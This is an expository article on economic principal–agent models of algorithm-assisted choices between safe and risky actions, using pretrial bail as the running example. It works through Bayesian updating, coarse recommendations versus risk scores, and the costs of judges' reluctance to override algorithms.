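# Principal–Agent Models of Algorithm-Assisted Choices Between Safe and Risky Actions

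## The designer, the algorithm and the person who decides

Principal–agent models of algorithm-assisted choice are small games that economists use to study advice from software. The *designer* builds an algorithm that produces a prediction or recommendation about a case. The *decision-maker* sees that output, adds whatever else he knows about the case, and chooses what to do. Economists call the designer the principal and the decision-maker her agent, because she bears the loss when he chooses wrongly.

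The usual example is bail. A judge must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial or release him. Before ruling, the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation. He also sees the defendant answer questions in court, and the algorithm doesn't have access to those answers. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) build their model around this case in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, and the set-up below mostly follows theirs.

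### States, actions and losses

A defendant is in the good state if he would come back to court and commit no crime after being released, and in the bad state if he would abscond or offend. Release is the *risky action* because it is best in the good state and harmful in the bad one. Detention is the *safe action* because it avoids that harm, but in the good state it jails someone who posed no danger. Nobody learns which state a jailed defendant was in, because the state depends on what he would have done if released. Researchers call data with this gap *selectively labelled*.

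The designer's losses fit in a table with two zeros.

| | Detain (safe) | Release (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Good state** | $c_I$ (Type I error) | 0 |
| **Bad state** | 0 | $c_{II}$ (Type II error) |

Suppose now that someone with these losses puts the probability of the bad state at $p$. If he releases, he loses $c_{II}$ with probability $p$, so the expected loss is $p\,c_{II}$. If he detains, he loses $c_I$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected loss is $(1-p)\,c_I$. He is indifferent where the two are equal:

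$$p\,c_{II} = (1-p)\,c_I \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}.$$

Above this *threshold* he prefers to detain and below it he prefers to release. (At the threshold itself either choice will do; McLaughlin and Spiess break the tie in favour of release.)

Suppose $c_I = 1$ and $c_{II} = 3$, so that a bad release is three times as bad as a needless detention. Then $p^* = 1/4$. For a defendant with a 20% risk, release has an expected loss of 0.6 and detention 0.8, so release is better. At 30% the losses are 0.9 and 0.7, so detention is better. Only the ratio of $c_{II}$ to $c_I$ affects the threshold. Detaining four defendants who each carry a 25% risk would, on average, mean three needless detentions and one prevented harm, which have equal weight under these values. The threshold is therefore a value judgement, and two people who agree on every fact about a defendant can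 still disagree about whether to release him.

### Who knows what, and when

The judge and the algorithm share some information, such as the defendant's sentencing history. Each also has a *private signal*, which is information about the case that the other lacks. The judge's signal, $H$, might be how the defendant answers a question. The machine's signal, $M$, might be a pattern visible only in a large database of past defendants. If either signal were uninformative, there would be little reason to combine the two.

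The game then runs in this order:

1. The designer fixes a rule that turns the machine's information into an output.
2. A defendant arrives, and with him the shared information and the signals $H$ and $M$.
3. The judge observes the shared information, $H$ and the algorithm's output, and he detains or releases.
4. The outcome follows, and both parties bear their losses.

The algorithm's output can be a *recommendation* of an action ("safe" or "risky") or a *risk score*, which gives a probability of the bad state. *Adherence* means choosing the recommended action, and *override* means choosing the other one.

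The first step matters because it commits the designer to her rule before any defendant appears. She therefore cannot change the message for a particular defendant she wants jailed. Software fits this assumption better than most human advisers do, because the same code runs on every case, although a designer can rewrite the code later.

The model also assumes that both parties know the joint distribution of the state and the signals. This means the judge knows how often the algorithm is wrong and in which direction, which is a lot to expect. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) makes a similar assumption in a related model and counts shared priors among that model's substantive limitations.

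### What the judge does with a message

A judge who knows the joint distribution can use Bayes' rule to calculate the *posterior probability*, which is the probability of the bad state given everything he has seen. The easiest way to apply the rule is to count the people in each group.

Imagine 1,000 defendants, 200 of them in the bad state. The algorithm outputs "safe" for 120 of those 200 and for 160 of the other 800. In court, the judge sometimes notices a reassuring sign, such as an employer who came to vouch for the defendant. The sign appears for 60% of good defendants and 20% of bad ones, whatever the algorithm's output. With the costs above, the judge's threshold is 25%.

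| Recommendation | Reassuring sign? | Bad | Good | Posterior | Judge's action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | 24 | 96 | 20% | Release | 72 |
| Safe | No | 96 | 64 | 60% | Detain | 64 |
| Risky | Yes | 16 | 384 | 4% | Release | 48 |
| Risky | No | 64 | 256 | 20% | Release | 192 |

The total loss is 376. A judge without the algorithm would release whenever he saw the sign and detain otherwise, for a loss of 440. Always following the algorithm would give a loss of 400. Researchers use the term *complementarity* for cases like this, where the human and the algorithm together do better than either alone.

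All of the gain over blind adherence comes from the first row, where the judge overrides the recommendation. If he releases someone after a "safe" recommendation, anyone who knows his threshold can infer that he saw the reassuring sign. They can't tell whether he saw it when he releases someone after a "risky" recommendation, because he would have done so either way.

A designer could replace the two recommendations with a score that reports the share of bad defendants in each group. That share is 43% for defendants with a "safe" recommendation (120 of 280) and 11% for those with a "risky" one (80 of 720). This score would be *calibrated*, meaning that among all defendants with a score of $s$, a share $s$ turn out to be in the bad state. A score of 20% for every one of the 1,000 defendants would also be calibrated, but it would not help the judge tell them apart. A calibrated score also doesn't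 settle an individual case, because it is an average over defendants with that score and the judge has seen something about the one in front of him.

Economists compare the usefulness of signals with an ordering due to the statistician David Blackwell, which Xu (2024) defines in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*. Whatever the signal, its posteriors must average out to the prior (here 20%). One signal is *more informative* than another if, for any prior, its posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of the other's, meaning that they have the same average but are more spread out. With only two messages, the interval between the two posteriors under the better signal contains the interval under the worse one. For example, a signal that leads to a posterior of 11% or 43% is more informative than one that leads to 15% or 30%.

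Blackwell's ordering is attractive because it does not depend on anyone's values. A Bayesian with any threshold does at least as well with the more informative signal. But the ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, a judge with no other information might choose between an algorithm whose messages lead to posteriors of 5% and 30% and one whose messages lead to 10% and 50%. If a bad release is three times as harmful as a needless detention, his losses per 1,000 defendants are equivalent to 480 needless detentions with the first algorithm and 350 with the second. If it is fifteen times as harmful, they are 720 and 800, so he prefers the first. So we may not be able to say which algorithm is more accurate until someone specifies how much worse one error is than the other.

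*Coarsening* a score, which means merging several of its values into one message, never makes it more informative. A recommendation shown without the score is a coarsened score whenever the underlying prediction takes more than two values.

### A principal without a contract

In most principal–agent theory, the principal writes a contract. For example, an employer who cannot watch a salesman all day pays him a commission. In the basic model of algorithmic advice, the designer cannot pay the judge, fine him or give him orders. Kamenica (2019) lists three broad ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, making an action easier for them, and changing their information. This designer can only change the judge's information. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) describe the same restriction in general terms. Their designer cannot change outcomes or force anyone's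 action, and can influence people only through what they know when they choose.

The restriction is often realistic. Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, points out that a prosecutor can choose which witnesses a jury hears but cannot bribe the jury. The restriction also leaves the principal worse off, which Luo illustrates with a manager who wants an employee to take on a particular project. The manager gets at most 5/8 from information alone, while payment alone gives her 1/2 and a mixture of the two gives her 3/4. A designer who could also pay might therefore do better than the basic model allows.

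Information alone can still have a surprisingly large effect on decisions. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example, in which a judge decides whether to convict defendants. He convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and it is common knowledge that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He must report his findings truthfully, but he can choose how to investigate. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation and convict 30% if the investigation were perfect.

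The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It points to guilt in $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 60\%$ of cases. Exactly half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. He reasons correctly and knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation, but convicting is still his best choice given the evidence. A designer whose aims differ from the judge's can influence his decisions in the same way by choosing what an algorithm reports.

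### Incentive frictions and information frictions

A judge with good advice may still make a decision the designer considers bad, for two kinds of reasons. In an *incentive friction*, the judge has different goals from the designer. In an *information friction*, he shares the designer's goals but misreads the evidence or has no way to learn how informative it is.

Suppose a designer would release any defendant whose risk is below 25%, but a judge detains one whose risk score is 15%. The judge may regard a bad release as nine times as harmful as a needless detention, which makes his threshold 10%. He would then disagree with the designer about every defendant whose risk lies between 10% and 25%, a range that Xu calls the disagreement interval. Or he may share the designer's threshold but react to "15%" as though it meant 30%. An outsider cannot tell from this one decision which explanation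 is right, and the remedies differ. A clearer display might help a judge who misreads the score, but not one who understands it and has a lower threshold.

Incentive frictions can arise even when a judge agrees with the designer about the two costs. He may especially fear overruling a recommendation and turning out to be wrong, which McLaughlin and Spiess study as *recommendation dependence*. Or he may prepare less carefully because the algorithm already supplies part of what he would have found (*effort crowd-out*).

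In the game that Guo and Spiess analyse, the designer and the judge have the same aims, and the only friction is informational. The algorithm selects a few facts from a long file instead of making a recommendation. Suppose its rule is to show a past failure to appear in court whenever the file contains one. A *sophisticated* judge who sees no such entry concludes that there is none. A *naive* judge ignores why the facts were selected and still thinks that the defendant may well have missed a hearing before. He can lose a great deal of information this way. Experience may not correct him, because when he detains a defendant, he doesn't find out whether that defendant would have appeared in court.

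In *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, Cowgill and Stevenson (2020) consider a designer who dislikes decision-makers' choices and shades the algorithm's predictions to influence them, for instance by reporting 8% when the honest figure is 15%. Shading removes information from the predictions, and decision-makers may respond by ignoring them. They conclude that the tactic has clear limits when the problem is decision-makers' preferences, and recommend that designers keep predictions separate from policy preferences.

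### Where the models come from

The oldest source of these models is the theory of delegation, which Bengt Holmström began in his 1978 doctoral thesis and a 1984 paper. His principal faces a better-informed agent and cannot make payments depend on what happens, so she limits the actions from which the agent may choose. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, summarise the central result, which is that the principal gives the agent more discretion the closer his preferences are to hers. In Sobel and Crawford (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*, the better-informed party is an adviser who sends a message to someone else, who then acts. In this literature, known as *cheap talk*, the adviser speaks after learning the facts and nothing binds him to a rule. In equilibrium he reports, in effect, only the range in which his information falls. In Bayesian persuasion,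 the framework of Kamenica and Gentzkow, the sender instead commits to a rule beforehand, as the designer of an algorithm does.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) proved in *Persuasion Meets Delegation* that, under fairly general conditions, every delegation problem, in which a principal restricts an agent's choices, has an equivalent persuasion problem, in which the principal restricts the agent's information. Solving one also solves the other. The equivalent problems have different payoffs, however, so for a given principal and agent, restricting choices generally leads to different results from restricting information.

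Economists began to apply these tools to algorithmic advice around 2020. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a principal should give authority to a machine whose choices suit her better or to a human who needs an incentive to make an effort. Cowgill and Stevenson's article appeared in the same journal that year. McLaughlin and Spiess followed in 2022 with the game between designer and judge described above. Xu then combined Holmström's question with Kamenica and Gentzkow's in a single model, in which the designer chooses both whether to leave the case to the human and what the algorithm reveals.

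## What theory predicts when the decision-maker shares the designer's aims

If the judge has the same two costs as the designer, understands how the algorithm works and feels no reluctance to override it, any avoidable loss comes from information that never reached him. This case is a useful benchmark for cases with frictions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a similar benchmark for experiments, the expected payoff of a rational Bayesian who has the participants' information. This payoff is an upper bound on what real participants can achieve.

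### An example with two uniform signals

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate their model with an example that can be solved by hand. The judge's signal $H$ and the machine's signal $M$ are now numbers between 0 and 1, and higher values make the bad state more likely. All values are equally likely, and neither signal helps predict the other. The defendant is in the bad state if $H + M \ge 1$, so someone who knew both numbers would never make a mistake.

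A judge who knows only that $H = 0.3$ knows the state is bad if $M$ is at least 0.7, which has a probability of 30%. In general, his probability of the bad state is $H$, so on his own he detains when $H$ is above $p^*$. Similarly, an algorithm deciding alone would detain when $M$ is above $p^*$.

Now let the algorithm output "risky" when $M \le 1/2$ and "safe" when $M > 1/2$. After "safe", the judge knows that $M$ lies in the upper half of its range. The state is bad if $M$ falls in the top $H$ of that half, so his posterior is $2H$ (or 1, once $H$ exceeds 1/2). After "risky", the same reasoning gives $2H - 1$ (or 0, if $H$ is below 1/2). He compares each posterior with $p^*$, which leads to these rules:

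- after "safe", release if $H \le p^*/2$;
- after "risky", release if $H \le (1 + p^*)/2$.

With equal costs the cut-offs are 1/4 and 3/4, and with $c_I = 1$ and $c_{II} = 3$ they are 1/8 and 5/8. In the equal-cost case, a judge who always applies the same threshold to the posterior will detain someone at $H = 0.3$ after a "safe" recommendation and release someone at $H = 0.7$ after a "risky" one, which an outsider might mistake for deference to the machine.

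### What a coarse message costs

McLaughlin and Spiess draw the losses in this example as areas on a diagram. The loss formula and the losses and bit counts that follow are new calculations based on their set-up.

Suppose a message reveals only that $M$ lies in a band of width $w$. For low enough $H$ the state is then certainly good, and for high enough $H$ it is certainly bad. In between is a stretch of $H$, also of length $w$, over which the posterior climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1. It reaches $p^*$ a share $p^*$ of the way along, and the judge puts his cut-off there. On a plot of $H$ against $M$, his mistakes form two right-angled triangles. The bad releases fill one with legs of length $p^*w$, and the needless detentions fill one with legs of length $(1-p^*)w$. The areas are probabilities, so the band adds an expected loss of

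$$c_{II}\frac{(p^*w)^2}{2} + c_I\frac{\big((1-p^*)w\big)^2}{2} = K_0\,\frac{w^2}{2}, \qquad K_0 = \frac{c_I\,c_{II}}{c_I + c_{II}}.$$

With $k$ equal bands, each has width $1/k$ and the total loss is $K_0/(2k)$.

| What the judge receives | Loss with both costs 1 | Loss with $c_I = 1$, $c_{II} = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Two messages, split at 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Three messages, split at 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
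| Ten equal bands | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| The full score | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm deciding alone incurs the same loss as the judge deciding alone, and a binary recommendation halves that loss. Returns diminish quickly after that. With equal costs, a third message reduces the loss by another 0.042 and a fourth by only 0.021.

In the first example, the full score leaves no loss because $H$ and $M$ together settle the state, which is unrealistic for bail. McLaughlin and Spiess have a second example in which the state stays random and the probability of the bad state is $(H+M)/2$. With equal costs of 1, the judge loses 0.375 alone, 0.344 with a binary recommendation split at 1/2, and 0.333 with the full score. The full score removes only a ninth of the judge's loss, and the binary recommendation already achieves three-quarters of that reduction. It does so well because coarse messages cause mistakes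 mainly when $H + M$ is close to 1, and in this example the two actions are then almost equally good. With $k$ equal bands, the shortfall from the full score is $1/(24k^2)$, so it shrinks much faster than in the first example. The loss from showing a recommendation instead of a score therefore depends heavily on how predictable the state is.

Using more messages can also increase the judge's loss. A judge who weighs both errors equally and has no private signal loses 0.25 with the two-way split but 0.278 with the three-way one, because the middle message leaves him with a 50% chance of being wrong. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) shows that one signal is more valuable than another, whatever a person's preferences and whatever else he can observe, only if each of its realisations either reveals the state or refines the realisation of the other signal. Splitting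 an existing band in two meets this condition, but replacing a cut at 1/2 with cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 does not, so the ranking of those two splits depends on what the judge already knows.

### The best advice is not the best decision

When $c_I = 1$ and $c_{II} = 3$, it is better for the algorithm to split its recommendations at $M = 1/2$ than at $M = 1/4$, the threshold above which it would choose "safe" if it were in charge.

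| Highest $M$ with a "risky" output | Loss if the judge must adhere | Loss if he decides for himself | Share of cases in which he adheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.234 | 81% |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 75% |

The split at 1/4 is right for a machine that takes the decision, since it builds the costs into the action. As advice it is lopsided. "Safe" covers three-quarters of all cases, so the judge learns little from it, and the loss from a band grows with the square of its width. The judge will apply the costs himself in any case, and what he needs from the machine is information about $M$. Two bands of equal width minimise the sum of the squares, so the best split is at 1/2 whatever the costs are. (A designer who measured success by adherence would choose the wrong split here.)

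The gap widens as the harms of the two errors become more unequal. If a bad release is 99 times as harmful as a needless detention, an algorithm that made the decisions itself would detain 99% of defendants. Recommending those decisions would lower the judge's loss only from 0.495 to 0.485, while a split at 1/2 would lower it to 0.248.

McLaughlin and Spiess use the example to prove that the two thresholds differ in general, and they connect the result to statistics, where Andrews and Shapiro's *A Model of Scientific Communication* (2021) distinguishes two ways to score a report. A report's *decision risk* is the expected loss if readers must do what it recommends. Its *communication risk* is the expected loss if readers update their beliefs on the report and then choose for themselves. The two criteria can rank two reports in opposite orders, as the two loss columns above do.

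Andrews and Shapiro give the example of a trial of deworming drugs. Everyone agrees that the drugs cannot reduce children's weight, but by chance the treated children may gain less than the others. If governments had to set their subsidy equal to the estimate, the analyst should replace any negative estimate with zero, which is certainly closer to the truth. If governments decide for themselves, she should report the negative number, because a more negative estimate is stronger evidence that the benefit is small. Researchers seem to report the negative number. A 1996 trial that Andrews and Shapiro cite, for example, reported average gains of 0.9 kg for treated children and 1.0 kg for untreated ones, without any such adjustment.

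In another example, which resembles the three-level recommendation, a trial finds several treatments equally promising. If physicians had to follow the analyst's recommendation, she would do best to pick one at random. When they are free to choose, she does better to report a tie, because a physician with some other reason to prefer one treatment can then act on it.

Andrews and Shapiro write about an audience of many readers with different beliefs, but they note that this audience can equally represent one person with information the analyst lacks. A judge who saw $H = 0.2$ and one who saw $H = 0.8$ are like two different readers. If there were only one possible reader, the analyst could work out that reader's best action and report it, and the distinction would vanish. It also vanishes, under some regularity conditions, for an analyst who minimises the worst-case loss over a convex set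 of beliefs (one that contains every mixture of its members). The designer in the bail model minimises average loss instead, so the distinction matters to her. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors* (2026) has the analyst report a whole posterior distribution, and bounds the audience's regret when that posterior is only an approximation and readers treat it as exact.

All of this relies on a reader who overrides for good reasons. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, drop that assumption and leave the reasons for overrides unexplained. They study a sequence of decisions, in which the person follows the algorithm with probability $\theta$ at each step and otherwise reverts to his usual practice:

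$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}.$$

Suppose the algorithm recommends a new treatment that works slightly better than the usual one if the doctor follows it up correctly. The doctor has never used it, and his usual next step would lead to a bad outcome. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's numerical example, the usual practice has a return of 0.5 and full adherence a return of 0.55. At 90% adherence the return is 0.455, which is worse than with no advice. The break-even point is 95%, and below it the designer should recommend the usual practice. They also show that, for any adherence level below 100%, there are problems in which the damage is arbitrarily large.

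A Bayesian judge who shares the designer's aims could not produce this result, because he could always ignore the advice. But in the same model with different payoffs at the second step, the doctor's habit corrects a flaw in the algorithm's plan, and partial adherence does better than either policy alone. So a designer learns little from the adherence rate until she knows which cases people override. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) makes people's responses part of the design problem. In its hiring example, a company chooses its recommendations for how managers will respond to them, although it observes neither the managers' private information nor their preferences.

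### What the action reveals

The designer sees the judge's action but not $H$. With equal costs and a split at 1/2, after "safe", a release shows that $H$ was at most 1/4, and a detention shows that it was higher. A judge who saw 0.26 and one who saw 0.99 would both detain, so the designer can't tell from the action which value the judge saw.

Information theory gives a way to measure this. The judge releases with probability 1/4 after "safe", so his action carries

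$$-\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 - \tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

about $H$, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss and the most that a choice between two actions can carry. Overrides are the more revealing actions. A release after "safe" narrows $H$ to a quarter of its range, which is worth 2 bits, while a detention only rules out that quarter and is worth 0.42.

Without the algorithm, the judge would release whenever $H \le 1/2$, and his action would carry one bit of information about $H$. With the complete score, it carries 0.72 bits on average. His actions reveal less about $H$ as the advice improves, even though his decisions get better. If people's choices track their private information less closely after an algorithm is introduced, that alone is not evidence of waste, and one would have to look at the losses to find out.

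Because actions are coarse, they are hard to learn from. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes to measure an algorithm's contribution by how much its predictions add to the information already in human decisions. In the uniform example with equal costs, $M$ is worth 0.25 to someone who has $H$, but 0.125 to an analyst who has only a record of what the judge would have done alone. An estimate based on decisions would therefore be half of what the algorithm can contribute when the judge uses it himself.

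Other decision-makers may also have to learn from actions, as when a second judge sees an earlier ruling but not the evidence behind it. In *Value of Information in Social Learning*, Sato and Shimizu (2025) study people who decide in sequence, each seeing a private signal and earlier actions. They look for signals that make everyone in the sequence better off whatever their preferences, and find that being more informative in Blackwell's ordering is not enough. Giving each person better private information can fail to benefit those who see others' actions but not their signals.

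### When cut-off rules fail

In the uniform example the judge releases everyone below some value of $H$, and the recommendation only shifts that value. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same pattern holds under three assumptions:

- *Conditional independence*: given the information that both parties share, $H$ and $M$ are unrelated.
- *A scalar index*: a single number summarises everything relevant in $H$, and another does so for $M$.
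- *Monotonicity*: a higher value of either number never lowers the probability of the bad state.

If the designer also chooses the best threshold for her recommendation, the judge's cut-off after "risky" is at or above $p^*$ and his cut-off after "safe" is at or below it. The assumptions don't guarantee that a threshold on $M$ is the best possible recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess consider only such thresholds, partly because people can understand them.

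Here is what can happen without independence. Imagine 100 defendants who made a reassuring impression in court and 100 who made a worrying one.

| Impression | Recommendation | Defendants | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | Safe | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Reassuring | Risky | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Worrying | Safe | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Worrying | Risky | 20 | 1 | 5% |

The defendants who worry the judge are riskier overall than those who reassure him (17% against 10%). Yet after a "safe" recommendation, a judge with a threshold of 25% should detain the reassuring defendants and release the worrying ones. This could happen if the algorithm outputs "safe" for both moderate and severe findings, but reassuring defendants receive it only for severe ones. A judge who refused to follow a rule that looks so perverse could do no better than release everyone. With losses of 1 and 3 for the two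 kinds of error, his total loss would be 81, against 69 under the best rule.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can happen even when the score is perfectly calibrated and the judge's own confidence rises with the true risk. They argue that a rational person would not detain one defendant and release another who looks worse on both counts, so the judge is unlikely to discover the best rule. They propose *alignment*, which requires that the true risk never fall when the score and the judge's confidence both rise. If violations are no larger than $\alpha$, some sensible-looking rule comes within $\alpha(c_{II} + \tfrac32 c_I)$ of the best possible loss, in the bail notation. A designer can achieve alignment by calibrating the score separately for each level of the judge's confidence, which the algorithm then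 needs as an input. In the table, that means reporting 40% for a reassuring defendant with a "safe" output and 20% for a worrying one.

Engineers met a related difficulty with networks of sensors that send short messages to a central station. *Decentralized Detection* shows that when the sensors' observations are conditionally independent, each sensor should choose its message with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable its reading is under each hypothesis. Without conditional independence, the problem becomes intractable. Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar find that threshold rules are no longer optimal when the measurements are conditionally dependent. The parallel is not exact, because the independence in these results is conditional on the true state. In the uniform example, $H$ and $M$ are independent overall but not within the bad state, where a low $H$ implies a high $M$.

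A single risk estimate can't summarize what the judge knows when he has two different kinds of information. Suppose he puts two defendants at 30%, one for risk of flight and the other for risk of violence. A message that makes flight unlikely could lower the first to 10% and leave the second at 30%. With a threshold of 25%, the judge should then release the first and detain the second, so no cut-off on his initial estimate describes the right decisions. Showing him selected facts, which Guo and Spiess study, might also be more useful than showing him a risk score.

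Without monotonicity, the meaning of one signal can depend on the other. In an extreme case, the state is bad when exactly one of $H$ and $M$ is above 1/2. Either signal alone is then worthless, so the judge puts the probability of a bad state at 50% whatever he sees in court. A binary recommendation that reveals whether $M$ is above 1/2 removes every error, but the judge has to detain defendants with high $H$ when $M$ is low and those with low $H$ when $M$ is high.

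The benchmark also requires the judge to know how the two signals are related, including how much they overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) represents this overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human knows. If the judge knows that share, overlap reduces what he gains from the algorithm but cannot make him worse off.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules for combining several parties' calibrated probabilities into one decision, such as averaging them or deferring to the more confident party. They prove that, when both kinds of error count equally, unless a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will in some settings be less accurate than the least accurate party.

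Averaging the judge's and the algorithm's estimates can lead to worse decisions than using either alone. Suppose each estimates the probability that a defendant is bad, for 150 defendants. Both estimate 60% for 40 defendants, of whom 20 are bad, and 10% for another 90, all of whom are good. They disagree about the remaining 20, all of whom are bad. The judge estimates 60% for ten of these and 10% for the other ten, and the algorithm does the reverse. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each alone is right about 120 defendants. Averaging gives 35% for the 20 disputed defendants, so they are all released, and only 110 decisions are right. A judge who knew the joint pattern would detain whenever either estimate was 60% and would be right 130 times.

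In the uniform example, by contrast, averaging $H$ and $M$ and detaining at 1/2 or above would be flawless if both kinds of error were equally bad. The judge cannot tell from the two probabilities alone which situation applies. The one exception Peng and colleagues allow is that it is always safe to defer to a calibrated party who is completely certain. Otherwise the judge needs some further structure, such as independence or data on both parties' predictions together with the outcomes. For bail, selective labelling makes such data hard to get.

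## What theory predicts when contradicting the algorithm carries a penalty

So far the judge has overruled the algorithm whenever the evidence favoured doing so. A real judge may hesitate, because a bad release looks worse afterwards if the algorithm recommended "safe". In the example with 1,000 defendants, fairly mild hesitation is enough to change the result. The judge there overrides the algorithm only for the 120 defendants with a "safe" recommendation and a reassuring sign. Releasing them leads to a loss of 72, because 24 are in the bad state, while detaining them would lead to a loss of 96. Now suppose a bad release against the algorithm's advice feels to him like a loss of 5 instead of 3. Releasing the group then feels like a loss of 120, so he detains them all. The total loss rises from 376 to 400, the same as if he always followed the algorithm.

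McLaughlin and Spiess call such preferences *recommendation-dependent*. Their judge knows what the recommendation means and updates his beliefs correctly, but the recommendation also affects how much he minds being wrong. A one-page version of their paper appeared in the 2023 proceedings of EC, an economics and computation conference, and RePEc, an index of economics research, lists a revision from October 2025.

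### Two extra losses

In the model, the judge feels an extra loss of $\Delta_I$ if he detains a defendant who was in the good state against a "risky" recommendation, and an extra loss of $\Delta_{II}$ if he releases a defendant who was in the bad state against a "safe" recommendation.

| What the judge does | His loss after "risky" | His loss after "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Detains in the good state | $c_I + \Delta_I$ | $c_I$ |
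| Releases in the bad state | $c_{II}$ | $c_{II} + \Delta_{II}$ |
| Chooses correctly | 0 | 0 |

He incurs no penalty for following a bad recommendation, or for an override that proves right. The designer's losses are still $c_I$ and $c_{II}$, since a needless detention harms her equally whatever the algorithm's output.

The judge's thresholds follow from the same comparison as before. After "safe", he is indifferent when $p\,(c_{II} + \Delta_{II}) = (1-p)\,c_I$. After "risky", he is indifferent when $p\,c_{II} = (1-p)(c_I + \Delta_I)$. Solving for $p$ gives

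$$p^{\text{safe}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}} \;\le\; p^* \;\le\; \frac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_I} = p^{\text{risky}}.$$

With $c_I = 1$, $c_{II} = 3$, $\Delta_I = 1$ and $\Delta_{II} = 2$, the judge detains defendants whose risk is above 17% after a "safe" recommendation and above 40% after a "risky" one, whereas the designer wants him to use 25% in both cases. He would therefore detain a defendant with a 20% risk who was rated "safe" and release one with a 35% risk who was rated "risky". These percentages already include the information in the recommendation, so he has no informational reason to treat the two defendants this way.

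The gap between the thresholds distinguishes this judge from one who regards bad releases as worse than the designer does. The second judge would have a lower threshold after both recommendations. An analyst who looked only at cases with a "safe" recommendation couldn't tell a judge with $c_{II} = 3$ and $\Delta_{II} = 2$ from one with $c_{II} = 5$ and no penalty.

### Why adherence and the designer's loss both rise

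McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if the designer's rule for issuing recommendations stays the same, a larger penalty makes the judge follow recommendations more often and makes the designer worse off. Neither result needs the independence and monotonicity assumptions that cut-off rules required.

When $\Delta_{II}$ rises, the judge follows "safe" recommendations at least as often as before. A "safe" recommendation still means the same thing, so his probability for each defendant doesn't change, but his threshold for detention falls. He still detains everyone he would have detained before, and he now also detains anyone whose probability lies between the new threshold and the old one. The same argument applies in reverse to $\Delta_I$. Adherence may stay the same over some range, because there may be no defendants between the two thresholds.

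For the designer, each additional detention is a mistake in expectation. If a defendant's probability $p$ is below $p^*$, detaining him instead of releasing him adds

$$(1-p)\,c_I - p\,c_{II} = (c_I + c_{II})(p^* - p)$$

to her expected loss. This is a small amount for defendants just below $p^*$, who are the first that the judge stops releasing. As the penalty grows, he also starts to detain defendants whom she would clearly want to release, and each of those costs her more.

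The penalty never causes a bad override. Since $p^{\text{safe}}$ is at most $p^*$, the designer, given the same information, would also release any defendant whom the judge still releases after "safe". She would likewise detain any defendant he still detains after "risky". So her loss cannot exceed what it would be if he always followed the same recommendations. When the penalty is very large, he overrides only when he has practically no chance of being wrong, so her loss approaches that level unless he is sometimes certain.

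### The uniform example with a penalty

In the uniform example, the state is bad when $H + M \ge 1$ and the algorithm outputs "safe" when $M > 1/2$. Let both errors cost 1 and let $\Delta_I = 0$. After "safe", the judge's posterior is $2H$, so he releases if

$$H \le \frac{1}{2(2 + \Delta_{II})}.$$

McLaughlin and Spiess derive this cut-off. The losses and bit counts below are new calculations based on it.

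| $\Delta_{II}$ | Releases after "safe" if $H$ is at most | Adherence after "safe" | Designer's loss | Bits about $H$ in the action after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.128 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 0.141 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 94% | 0.160 | 0.34 |
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 0.1875 | 0 |

The penalty adds $\frac{1}{16}\left(\frac{\Delta_{II}}{2+\Delta_{II}}\right)^2$ to the designer's loss. A penalty half as large as the harm raises her loss by only 2%, although it removes a fifth of the judge's overrides of "safe". A penalty twice as large as the harm raises her loss by 12.5% and halves the number of these overrides.

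The remaining overrides are more informative about $H$. With $\Delta_{II} = 2$, a release after "safe" shows that $H$ is in the lowest eighth of its range, which gives 3 bits of information instead of 2. But such releases are now rare, and a detention gives only 0.19 bits, so the average information per decision falls. The full score also makes his actions less informative, but it improves his decisions. The penalty makes his decisions worse while his advice stays the same, so his private information is wasted.

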